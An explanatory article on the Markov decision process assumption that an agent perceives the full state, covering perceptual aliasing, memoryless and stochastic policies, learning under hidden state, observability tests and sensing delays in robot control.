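# The assumption that an agent perceives the full state of its environment, and why it fails in real control tasks

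## What a Markov decision process assumes about perception

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions. At each step the agent picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and its situation then changes, depending partly on the action and partly on chance. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s. It later became the common framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from the rewards it receives.

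A Markov decision process (MDP) assumes that the agent always knows the current state of its environment, even if it is unsure what its actions will do. Robots and other physical controllers rarely have that certainty, since some objects are hidden behind others and instruments give noisy readings. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described a version of the model with incomplete information in 1965.

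### The parts of the model

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) writes an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is a finite set of states, and A is a finite set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R gives the expected immediate reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight later rewards get.

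In a Markov decision process, the state includes everything about the past that helps predict the future, given the actions still to come. The probability of each next state therefore depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state. This is called the Markov property. An observation is what the agent's sensors deliver at one time step, and it may not be enough to identify the state.

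The agent tries to maximize its average return, which is the sum of future rewards, each discounted by how far off it is: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the average total is the same without discounting if the run has a probability of 1 − γ, here 0.2, of ending at each step.

A policy is a rule that uses the information available to the agent to choose an action or assign a probability to each action. In an MDP, that information is the state itself, so a policy can be a table with one entry per state.

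### A robot with two states

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's high-level decisions depend only on whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Searching yields more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and the robot receives a reward of −3 if the battery runs out and someone has to rescue it.

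Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols. Suppose a search brings in 3 cans on average, a wait brings in 1, and γ = 0.8. A search that starts with a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.75 and low otherwise. A search that starts with a low battery leaves it low with probability 0.4 and empties it with probability 0.6, after which the rescuers charge it back to high. The expected immediate reward for searching on a low battery is then 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.6.

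Let V(s) stand for the largest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. Writing H for the value of a high battery and L for the value of a low one gives two equations:

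H = max { 3 + 0.8(0.75H + 0.25L), 1 + 0.8H }

L = max { −0.6 + 0.8(0.6H + 0.4L), 1 + 0.8L, 0.8H }

The entries for H stand for searching and waiting, and those for L for searching, waiting and recharging. One way to solve the two equations is to guess the best actions and check the guess. Suppose the robot should search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Then L = 0.8H, and substituting this into the search entry for H gives H = 3 + 0.6H + 0.16H, so H = 12.5 and L = 10. Waiting on a high battery is worth 11, which is less than 12.5, and on a low battery searching is worth 8.6 and waiting 9, both less than 10. The guess therefore satisfies both equations, and since they have only one solution, no other policy does better. A robot that always waits gets a return of 5.

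The best policy is therefore a table with two entries. The robot can use it only if it can find out which entry applies.

### Adding observations to the model

A robot with an unreliable battery gauge needs a larger model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state and instead receives observations that depend on it. Kaelbling and colleagues write it as (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), where Ω is a finite set of observations and O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent receives observation o after taking action a and landing in state s′. Poole and Mackworth, in *Partially Observable Decision Processes*, describe the POMDP as an MDP combined with a hidden Markov model, which represents a randomly changing state that an observer can track only through noisy signals. They also include a probability distribution over the starting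 state, which matters because the agent cannot observe that state directly.

Suppose the gauge shows the right level nine times out of ten. Then O(high, a, "high") = 0.9 and O(low, a, "high") = 0.1 for every action a, so a reading of "high" leaves some doubt. If the gauge is always right, the POMDP is an MDP again. In general, an MDP is a POMDP in which Ω = S and the observation equals the state with probability 1. The labels don't matter, so a gauge with a green light for high and a red light for low would work equally well for the robot, because each light can appear in only one state.

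*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the environments in which language models work as agents, still defines full observability by the same condition, Ω = S. One of its examples is GVGAI-LLM, a benchmark that gives the model a text description of a game's status and principles at every step.

### Three assumptions in one

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) wrote in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that formulating a problem as an MDP "requires that the agent's sensors return the complete state of the environment". They used "state" in the strict sense from control theory. This requirement contains three assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

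**The observation identifies the state.** Each reading must be compatible with only one state, and the noisy gauge breaks this rule. The agent does not need to know T or R in advance, because a learning algorithm for MDPs can discover by trial and error what each action does. But the algorithm must be able to identify the state it was in on every trial, or it will assign the results to the wrong entry in its table.

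**The state holds everything needed for prediction.** Even a perfectly accurate gauge may not provide this. Suppose the charge falls gradually and the gauge shows "high" whenever the battery is more than half full. A robot that has made four searches since its last recharge is closer to the threshold than one that has made none, so its next search is more likely to end with a low battery. The single probability of 0.25 is then wrong for at least one of these robots, and "high" is not strictly a state. A modeller can fix the prediction by defining the state as the exact charge, but then the robot cannot perceive the full state, because its gauge shows only two levels. People who build POMDPs deliberately enlarge S until it suffices for prediction and accept that the agent cannot see all of it.

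**The agent is not itself part of the state.** S, T and R describe the world, and the policy acts on it from outside, as a table that no transition can alter. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors, joints and sensors. The soda-can robot's battery is therefore part of the environment, although the robot carries it. In a real machine the same battery would also power the processor that chooses the actions, but the model has no state in which low voltage makes the processor choose wrongly, or in which someone has rewritten its program. A modeller could add such states, but some part that makes the choice would still be outside S. The agent in a POMDP is also outside S.

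### What the assumption buys

Every finite MDP with discounted return has a fixed, deterministic policy that uses only the current state and is optimal from every starting state. Kaelbling and colleagues credit this result to Ronald Howard.

The Bellman equation shows why an agent that perceives the full state can act optimally without memory. What can happen after the agent reaches state s does not depend on how it got there, so the best continuation from s is the same after every past. Randomness doesn't help either, because an agent that mixes several actions gets a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The policy also need not change over time, because with an endless discounted future the agent faces the same problem whenever it reaches s.

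With a deadline, the soda-can robot's best action depends on the time left as well as the battery level. If the battery is low and one step is left, the robot should wait, because waiting earns 1 and recharging earns nothing. With two steps left, it should recharge and then search, which is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 1.8 for waiting twice.

Full observation greatly reduces the number of policies that need comparing. The soda-can robot has two possible actions in one state and three in the other, which gives six deterministic policies. If its choice could depend on its last ten gauge readings, there would be 1,024 possible sequences and 6⁵¹² deterministic policies, a number with 399 digits. Full observation guarantees that none of these beats the best of the six. The guarantee no longer holds when two states share an observation, and the loss from acting on the current observation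 alone can then be arbitrarily large.

### Where the assumption enters

The assumption that an agent perceives the full state seems to enter when a modeller declares that certain sensor readings are the state of an MDP. The definition of an MDP does not specify what any particular robot perceives. Sutton and Barto describe the Markov property as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", and they allow the state to include memories of past sensations. The full history of actions and observations always has this property, though it grows without limit.

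Modellers often treat sensor readings as states. In Sutton and Barto's example of a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that makes useful chemicals, the states are likely to be readings from thermocouples and other sensors, together with labels for the ingredients and the target chemical. Whether this list includes everything about the vat that affects its future depends on chemistry and biology, and can't be determined from the mathematics. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, uses MDPs for most of a course on robots and virtual characters, but grants that in many situations the controller must also use memory and manage its own sensing. Singh and colleagues noted that algorithms designed for MDPs can be run on problems with hidden state by treating sensor readings as states, and that this had worked well on some problems, although no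 theory explained when it would.

The choice of what to call the state can change the optimal value function. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that learn video games from the pixels on the screen. Researchers usually call the screens states, although strictly they are observations, and usually shrink each image before the program uses it. Researchers can count the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of the environment, and the two descriptions generally have different optimal value functions.

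Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one available action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner's only candidate prediction is 0.5 for both. This prediction is wrong in each situation if the two count as separate states, but exactly right if an earlier processing step has merged them. The learner behaves identically either way, yet a standard analysis guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under the merged description and only −0.5 under the other. Jiang adds that partial observability does not cause this problem, since one can always treat histories as states. The example shows that the true state of a problem can depend on whether the modeller defines it before or after the processing step.

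In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) called reducing raw observations to MDP states "an art that involves significant effort by designers", and proposed a formal criterion so that a program could search for good states itself.

### Two meanings of "embedded agent"

Singh and colleagues wrote about "embedded agents" in the older sense of the term, meaning agents coupled to a world through sensors and actuators. Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, define them as computer systems that "sense and act on their environments". The paper models the world and the agent as two automata, each with an internal state that changes in response to signals from the other.

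Kaelbling and Rosenschein define exactly what information a sensor reading gives the agent. A variable inside the machine carries the information that p if p is true in every world state in which the variable has its current value. By this definition, sensors return the complete state only when each combination of readings is compatible with a single state of the world. Any processing step that maps different inputs to the same output loses information, which they call a form of forgetting.

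The newer use comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. An embedded agent in this sense is made of parts of the world it models. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the idea with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, so her own action is one of the facts about that world. She is too small to store a detailed model of it, and because she is made of the same material as everything else, the world can change her and she can change herself.

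Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of an agent like Emmy:

- it has no well-defined channels for input and output;
- it is smaller than its environment;
- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- it consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

"Embedded Agency" calls agents like Alexei, its example of a video game player, dualistic because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Its formal example is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised and that no computer could run. AIXI plans over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Although it is dualistic, it is not given the environment's state and chooses each action from its past actions, observations and rewards. Alexei, too, may be unsure which game he is playing.

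Most agents called "embedded" in the 1990s are dualistic by this standard. Kaelbling and Rosenschein model the agent and its environment as two separate automata joined by signals. The soda-can robot's designers also model it as separate from its environment, like Alexei, although the physical robot is part of its environment, like Emmy.

An agent can also be part of a world that has a Markov state. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts from a Markov process that can carry out any computation, and defines an embedded agent as an automaton that runs on the state of that process. The state of the world is still enough to predict what comes next, including what the agent will do.

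## What goes wrong when two states look the same

A robot going from an office to a printer may reach either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. *State-Free Deterministic Policies* uses this example to examine how well a program can do if it treats its observations as states. A table that lists one move per observation has only one move for "hall", so a robot that always follows the table must make the wrong move in one of the two places.

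Perceptual aliasing occurs when two or more states that require different actions produce the same observation. If the same action is best in two states that look alike, confusing them doesn't affect the choice of action. Whitehead and Ballard encountered perceptual aliasing around 1990 in robots that could choose where to point their sensors.

A policy that uses only the current observation is memoryless. Singh and colleagues studied such policies because the alternative, estimating the hidden state from past readings, seemed to them too demanding. It usually required knowing the number of states in advance, it took a lot of data and computation, and whatever the controller learned before the estimates became accurate was wasted.

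### Two states and one observation

Their smallest example has two states and two actions, A and B. A is the right action in one state and B in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. Both states produce the same observation, so the observation doesn't show which action is right. The returns below are for R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

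| Policy | Start where A is right | Start where B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Right action in each state (needs full observation) | 10 | 10 |
| Always A | −8 | −10 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B, … | 10 | 8 |

An agent that sees the state receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A deterministic memoryless agent can only choose A forever or B forever. If it always chooses A and starts in the state where A is right, it receives 1, moves to the other state, and then receives −1 at every step. Its return is 1 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −8, and always choosing B does no better.

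The loss from confusing the two states is therefore 18, or 2γR/(1 − γ) in general, which grows without limit as R grows. The deterministic policy also gets the lowest possible payoff at every step after the first. This is perhaps more telling than the size of the loss, since multiplying all the rewards by a hundred would widen the gap between any two policies. Singh and colleagues concluded that there was no basis for the general hope that MDP algorithms would get only gradually worse as more of the state became hidden.

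Flipping a coin is much better than always choosing the same action. Randomness cannot help in an MDP, but here a fixed choice traps the agent in the state where that choice is wrong, and an occasional different action lets it out. If the agent picks A with probability p, it spends a fraction p of its time in the state where B is right, and its average payoff per step is −(2p − 1)². The two deterministic policies, p = 0 and p = 1, give the lowest payoff, and a fair coin gives the highest. A slightly unfair coin does little harm, since p = 0.6 lowers the average payoff by only 0.04. Singh and colleagues compare this with zero-sum games, where the best strategy is often random because the opponent's choice is hidden.

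Choosing actions by coin flip still returns 10 less than full observation, and most of that gap comes from a lack of memory. Switching actions is correct at every step after the first, because a right action moves the agent to the other state, where the other action is right, and a wrong action leaves it in the same state, where it still needs to take the other action. The return from alternating is therefore at worst −1 + 9 = 8, and it averages 9 if both starting states are equally likely. This is nine tenths of the return with perfect sensors, and the agent needs no useful sensors to get it, only a memory of its last action.

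Singh and colleagues set alternation aside because it requires the agent to keep track of time, and an agent with that much memory could also use it to estimate the state. Later researchers have returned to policies that vary with time. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, cite a 2024 result by Sinha and others that policies which repeat in a cycle can outperform stationary ones, and they let the policy in their own method differ from step to step.

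### What TD(0) converges to

The policies compared so far were worked out in advance. A learning program has to find a policy from experience, and the standard rules for doing so rely on the Markov property. Richard Sutton's TD(0) rule estimates how good a fixed policy is. After each step, it moves the estimate V(o) for the current observation slightly toward r + γV(o′), where r is the reward just received and o′ is the next observation.

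When each observation is a state, the estimates converge to the true values. Singh and colleagues proved that under aliasing they still converge, provided that the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way and the policy keeps visiting every state. The limit is the solution of

V(o) = Σₛ P(s | o) [ R(s) + γ Σₒ′ P(s, o′) V(o′) ]

Here P(s | o) is the long-run fraction of occurrences of o in which the hidden state is s. R(s) is the expected reward in s, and P(s, o′) is the probability that the next observation from s is o′. All three depend on the policy.

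Each hidden state has an ordinary value, the expected return that follows from it, whether or not the agent can see the state. The natural value of an observation o is the average of those values, weighted by P(s | o). The TD(0) equation generally gives a different value because it uses the value of the next observation, V(o′), which averages over every state that looks like o′, including states the agent could not have reached from s.

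Sutton gave an example with six states and five observations. Two of the observations, here called "left" and "right", both lead to a third without any payoff.

That third observation covers two hidden states. The left route always leads to the one that gives a reward of 2 on the next step, and the right route leads to the one that gives no reward. TD(0) gives both routes the same value because each is followed by a reward of zero and the same observation. Suppose the two routes are equally common, γ = 0.9, and nothing differs afterwards. Counting only this reward, TD(0) values the shared observation at 1 and both routes at 0.9, while the true values of the left and right routes are 1.8 and 0.

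Rules that look further ahead do better. TD(λ), a family of rules that average predictions over several steps, gives left a higher value than right whenever λ is greater than 0. In tasks that end at a goal, the version with λ = 1, which averages the complete returns the agent received, produces the correct values.

### Q-learning depends on how the agent explored

Q-learning estimates Q(o, a), the return from taking action a now and the best actions afterwards. Its great advantage in an MDP is that the agent can explore almost any way it likes. As long as it keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates converge to the same numbers. Singh and colleagues showed that hidden state removes this advantage. If the agent explores with a fixed policy that sometimes tries every action, Q-learning converges to the solution of

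Q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o, a) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₒ′ P(s, a, o′) maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′) ]

When the agent saw o and took a, the hidden state was s a fraction P(s | o, a) of the time. That fraction depends on where the exploring policy tends to take the agent.

In the two-state example, an agent that explores by choosing A 90% of the time spends 90% of its time in the state where B is right. B's average reward is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and A's is −0.8. Solving the equation gives Q(B) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8 and Q(A) = −0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.4. B has the higher value, so the program selects it at every step and predicts a return of 8, but the actual return from always choosing B is −8 or −10. If the agent had explored by choosing B 90% of the time, the program would have selected A and predicted the same return of 8.

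The problem remains even if the agent acts on its latest estimates while learning. Once it favours B, it spends most of its time in the state where A is right, and its estimates begin to shift toward A. Q-learning is also designed to find a deterministic policy, so the resulting policy would not choose between A and B at random even if the learned values were accurate.

### Why no policy need be best for every observation

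An MDP always has one policy that is best from every state. Under aliasing, several states share a single table entry, so changing that entry may improve results from one state but worsen them from another.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has four states, three observations and payoffs of 100 and −100. The agent chooses between A and B only at the observation that two of the states share. Choosing A more often raises the value of one of the other two observations and lowers the value of the second. Assigning values to the hidden states instead does not remove the conflict, because A is best in one of the two look-alike states and B is best in the other.

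The earlier two-state problem has a milder conflict. If the agent starts in the state where A is right, the best memoryless policy chooses A with probability 0.53 and earns about 0.03, slightly more than it would by flipping a fair coin. If the agent starts in the other state, where B is right, the best policy chooses B with probability 0.53.

Comparing policies therefore requires choosing how much weight to give each observation's value. Singh and colleagues argue that weighting by the starting observation gives the start too much influence in a task that never ends. They prefer to weight each observation by how often it occurs, which is equivalent to maximizing the average payoff per step. Let W be the average value with these weights, ρ the average payoff per step, and γ the discount factor. One more step leaves the long-run frequencies unchanged, so W = ρ + γW, and hence W = ρ/(1 − γ).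 The discount factor changes the size of W but not the ranking of policies.

They admit that this definition of an optimal policy is "somewhat arbitrary", since only the cost of computation justifies leaving out policies with memory.

### How hard the best memoryless policy is to find

Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and finding one would prove that P = NP. According to *My Brain is Full* (2013), even a polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed a good approximation could exist only if P = NP. The same paper extends the hardness result to policies with a fixed amount of memory by treating the memory's contents as part of the state.

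The search remains hard when random policies are allowed. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) proved that it is NP-hard even for an agent that sees nothing and draws every action from the same fixed distribution. The problem is trivial if the agent must be deterministic, because it then always repeats one action and one can try each in turn.

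The proof starts from a network in which each node has three neighbours. The agent chooses which node to move to, and it receives a penalty if it chooses its current node or a neighbour of that node. Apart from a constant, the expected penalty is the chance that two independent random choices give the same node or neighbouring nodes. The agent can minimize this by choosing uniformly at random from the largest set of nodes in which no two are neighbours. The lowest possible expected penalty therefore determines the size of that set, and finding that size is a well-known NP-hard problem.

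Practical methods usually find only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. The method of van Zuijlen and Antunes changes the policy at one time step, recalculates, and moves on to a neighbouring step. In an MDP a program can improve every step at once, but under aliasing a new action at one step changes which hidden states produce later observations. Each change leaves the return the same or higher, and the method stops when no change at a single step would raise it.

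### Simple methods that do well anyway

These hardness results concern the worst case. In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh (1998) argued that many actual problems might be much easier, and tested a standard algorithm, Sarsa(λ), on four problems from earlier papers. Sarsa(λ) learns values for pairs of observations and actions. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited pairs, and uses each new reward to update the values of all those pairs, the most recent ones most strongly.

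| Problem | Measure | Sarsa(λ), memoryless | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 46 starting cells | Total steps to the goal from all starts | 416 | 404 with full observation |
| Office with 89 states | Trials that reach the goal within 251 steps | 77% | 58.6% for an earlier hybrid method |
| Grid with 11 states | Average reward per step | 0.024 | 0.12 with memory |
| Shuttle between two space stations | Average reward per step | 1.02 | 1.81 with memory |

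In the larger grid the agent sees only the eight surrounding cells, and there are about 10¹⁸ possible memoryless policies. Sarsa(λ) matched the best of them, which Littman had found with an exhaustive method that required a lot of computation. The office result is more surprising, because the robot gets a correct observation only 70% of the time. The weakness of the earlier methods, which had to approximate, is probably a better explanation than memory being useless. The hybrid method also took fewer steps to reach the goal in its typical trial, 51 compared with 73.

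On the other two problems, Loch and Singh checked every memoryless policy and confirmed that Sarsa(λ) had found the best one, but even that policy performed poorly. In the small grid, three cells look the same and one of them is next to a penalty cell. The safe move from that cell is north, so the agent also goes north in the other two, where it bumps into a corner until it happens to slip sideways. Letting the policy also use the previous observation raised the average reward from 0.024 to 0.112. The shuttle loses 3 if it hits a station while moving forward, so its best memoryless policy never moves forward. A policy that also used two previous observations earned 1.804, about as much as the best methods with memory.

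The traces seem essential. In *The effect of eligibility traces on finding optimal memoryless policies*, Loch cut them off after a fixed number of steps. With one step, the algorithm failed to find the best known policy on three of the four problems, and its success rate in the office fell to 51%. With two steps, it found that policy on all four. Sutton's example may explain the improvement, since an update that reaches back two steps can connect the payoff of 2 with the left route, past the observation that hides the difference. Loch tried and failed to construct a problem that needed a longer trace, but had no proof that two steps are always enough.

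Sarsa(λ) still produces deterministic policies. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, presents a method that learns stochastic ones. The method estimates how much better or worse than average each action is after each observation, then slightly raises the probability of the better actions. The paper proves that if these changes are small enough, they increase the average reward until the policy reaches a local optimum.

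Williams and Singh tested a variant of the method in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. On the two-state problem, it started with probabilities of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B and approached one half for each. Equal probabilities give an average reward of 0, compared with −1 for a deterministic policy. In the small grid, its random policy averaged a reward of 0.047 per step, about twice the deterministic policy's 0.024 but well short of the 0.12 possible with memory.

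Their most practical test was a queue in which a program assigns each arriving job to one of three servers. The program sees the job's type but not how busy the servers are. Each server is fastest at one type, and the best deterministic policy sends every job to its matching server. Half of all jobs are of the first type, so the server for that type fills up, and the policy places only 87% of jobs and drops the rest. The learned policy sent about a quarter of the first-type jobs to the server whose own type is rarest, and placed 95% of all jobs.

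Random policies may not have such an advantage everywhere. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a 2023 study by Cohen and Parmentier that casts doubt on it, and they prefer deterministic policies where safety depends on predictable behaviour. Cohen and Parmentier computed memoryless policies for a large collection of POMDPs and came within 20% of the optimal value in 60% of them, which is far better than the two-state example would suggest.

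Loch and Singh speculated that most well-designed engineering problems have a good policy that needs little or no memory. Loch suggested learning the best memoryless policy for a given set of sensors. If it performs badly, the designer can add sensors or finer distinctions and try again.

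## Where physical control tasks hide information

*MEMBOT* (2025), a paper on robots whose sensors sometimes cut out, attributes partial observability in robotics to limited, noisy or ambiguous sensor data. Delays and the unknown plans of people and other machines also hide information. Adding a sensor helps only if it measures something the controller lacks. A controller can recover some of the missing information from its past readings and actions, but memory can't help with information that this history doesn't contain.

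### Quantities that no sensor measures

A single camera image shows where a moving object is but not how fast it is moving. *μVLA* (2026), a paper on memory in neural networks that control robots from images and instructions, includes a simulated task in which a robot has to intercept a moving object. A fast object and a slow one look the same as they pass through the same spot, but the robot has to move differently to intercept each. This is called perceptual aliasing. A common remedy is to give the program the last four images instead of one. Baisero, in *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*, notes that such a stack comes much closer to a Markov state because it shows movement, but the designer has to know the task well enough to judge how many images it needs.

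Friction with the ground is hard to observe. *Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (2023) studies a rover whose wheels slip by a hidden and changing amount. A sensor that counts wheel turns gives the distance travelled on firm ground, but on loose sand, wheels that turn far enough to cover 10 metres may move the rover only 7. The same motor command then has different results in places where the wheel sensor gives the same reading.

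In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) mention slow changes that a controller usually can't observe, such as wear on motors and joints and buildup in pipes and vents. They point out that hidden state is often mistaken for something else. Sensor wear looks like noise, and differences between individual robots look like random variation. As a pump loses efficiency, the system's dynamics seem to change, although a modeller could keep them fixed by adding the pump's condition to the state.

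Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested how much such quantities matter by training controllers for four simulated bodies and then changing properties such as the length of a limb, its friction with the ground or the damping of its joints. In many cases the trained controller failed completely. A programmer can read all these quantities from a simulator, and van Zuijlen and Antunes note that positions, velocities and contact forces are often available during simulated training but not on the real robot.

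### A test of what the readings reveal

Control engineers can often work out in advance whether a history of sensor readings determines the state. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced this property, called observability, around 1960. The basic test applies to linear systems, in which the next state and the sensor reading are weighted sums of the current state variables and the control signals.

Consider a cart on a straight track. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity v, and a sensor measures only the position. With steps of one second,

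x′ = x + v,  v′ = v + u,  y = x

Here y is the reading, and u is the change in velocity that the motor causes, which the controller knows. After subtracting the motor's effect, each reading is a weighted sum of the starting position and the starting velocity. The first reading is the starting position, so its weights are (1, 0). One second later the cart has moved by v, so the weights of the second reading are (1, 1).

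These weights form the rows of the observability matrix. The matrix's rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. The system is observable if the rank equals the number of state variables. The cart has two state variables and its matrix has rank 2, so two readings are enough to determine its starting state. If they are 2.0 and 2.3 metres, the cart started at 2.0 metres with a velocity of 0.3 metres per second.

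Now suppose the sensor adds an unknown constant bias b to every reading, so that y = x + b. The bias affects the controller's future readings, so it belongs in the state, which now has three variables. The first three readings have the weights (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The third row is twice the second minus the first, so the rank is still 2. Every later row has the form (1, k, 1) and is also a combination of the first two, so readings after the second add no information about the state.

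Readings of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 metres could equally come from a cart that started at 2.0 metres with an accurate sensor or from one that started at 1.5 metres with a sensor that reads half a metre too high. The two carts will keep producing identical readings whatever the motor does next.

A single known reference point is enough to determine the sensor's bias. If the cart touches a switch at the 4-metre mark while the sensor reads 4.5, the bias is 0.5 metres. Measuring the true position adds a row such as (1, 0, 0), with no weight on the bias, to the observability matrix and raises its rank to 3.

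A controller can do some tasks without knowing the missing variable. If the cart's position readings have a constant bias, subtracting one reading from another cancels it, so the controller can still work out the velocity exactly. The bias is therefore harmless if the cart only has to hold a steady speed, but not if it has to stop just short of a wall. Engineers use the term functional observability when the readings determine the quantity that matters, even if they don't determine other parts of the state.

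How much an agent can infer from past measurements can also depend on how the system moved. Suppose the motor is off and friction removes an unknown fraction f of the cart's velocity every second. If the cart moves 0.30 metres in one second and 0.24 in the next, f must be 0.2. If the cart is standing still, it moves 0 metres in both seconds whatever the value of f. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a robot policy with memory can infer a velocity, the type of contact with an object or a slowly changing payload, but only from a history that contains informative measurements. Training must also teach the policy to use them.

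### Noise and drift

The rank of the observability matrix doesn't depend on how accurate the readings are. Suppose each reading from the cart's sensor has an unbiased random error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Two readings one second apart then give the velocity with an error of about 1.4 centimetres per second. Two readings a tenth of a second apart give it with an error of about 14 centimetres per second, because the same position error is divided by a tenth of the time.

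Fitting a straight line through eleven readings, spaced evenly over one second, reduces the error in the velocity estimate to just under 1 centimetre per second. This works only if the velocity is constant during that second. A longer history averages out more noise but makes the estimate slower to respond to a real change. The Kalman filter, a standard estimator for linear systems, balances these two effects.

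Drift is a bias that changes slowly, and averaging does little to reduce it. If the bias changes by a random amount of about 1 millimetre every second, the typical error after a perfect calibration is 1 centimetre after 100 seconds and 10 centimetres after 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours). The cart therefore has to return to its reference switch now and then to recalibrate.

Sensors also fail outright. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulated sensors that get stuck on their last value and sensors that drop out, leaving the controller with a default value. In both cases, the hidden variable is whether the sensor is working. Both kinds of failure lowered performance significantly. At low levels of failure, stuck sensors did less harm, probably because the last reading is usually closer to the true value than a default is.

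In the same experiments, the researchers added readings of pure noise to the normal observations. These had little effect in three of the four tasks, apart from slowing learning in some cases. A learning program can learn to ignore a sensor that is always useless, but if it ignored one that is right most of the time, it would lose the good readings along with the bad ones.

### Objects out of sight

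An accurate sensor can still miss an object that is behind the robot, around a corner or inside a box. In one of the *μVLA* tasks, a robot has to push the cup that hides a ball. The current image doesn't show where the ball is, so the robot has to rely on earlier images. In another task, one of five coloured lamps lights up briefly, and the robot has to grasp the object of that colour after the lamp goes out.

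If a hidden object keeps moving, a robot has to remember its speed as well as its last position. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, simulated a target that disappears from view before the robot is allowed to move, and the robot has to match the target's speed to intercept it. They tested several kinds of memory with Diffusion Policy, a method that learns movements from demonstrations. At ten images per second, the robot succeeded in 8.7% of cases without memory, 30% with a short stack of recent images, and 55.3% with the best memory.

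The 30% success rate suggests that a few images are enough to recover some of the speed information. Even with the best memory, the agent failed in almost half the cases, so recovering the missing information seems to be only part of the difficulty.

### Delay between sensing and acting

Suppose a vehicle's brakes respond half a second after each command. A controller that acts on the current speed alone will keep commanding more braking, because the speed hasn't changed yet, and the vehicle will then brake too hard. In work cited by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, Hester and Stone dealt with slow brakes on a robot vehicle by adding recent history to the state so that the program could learn the effects of the delay.

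With a delay of three steps, the action that takes effect at time t is the one the agent chose at time t − 3. The next state sₜ₊₁ depends on sₜ and aₜ₋₃. Two situations with the same sₜ can have different actions waiting to take effect, and therefore different futures, so sₜ alone no longer has the Markov property. The agent can restore it by treating the following list as the state:

(sₜ, aₜ₋₃, aₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁)

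At the next step, the oldest action drops out and the new one joins the end, giving (sₜ₊₁, aₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁, aₜ). The probabilities for this new list depend only on the current list and aₜ. Baisero's general reason for keeping past actions in the history is that an action may change a part of the state that no observation shows.

The state space grows when the state includes the actions still waiting to take effect. An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has 10 × 4³ = 640 augmented states when the delay is three steps. A table with one value for each state and action grows from 40 entries to 2,560. Doubling the delay to six steps gives 40,960 states. A neural network doesn't need the table and can take the waiting actions as extra inputs. For a simulated humanoid with 67 readings and 21 motor signals, a delay of three steps adds 63 inputs.

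The same method works when observations arrive late. The agent combines the most recent state it has received with the actions it has taken since. The agent may not know the current state exactly, but it has all the available information about that state.

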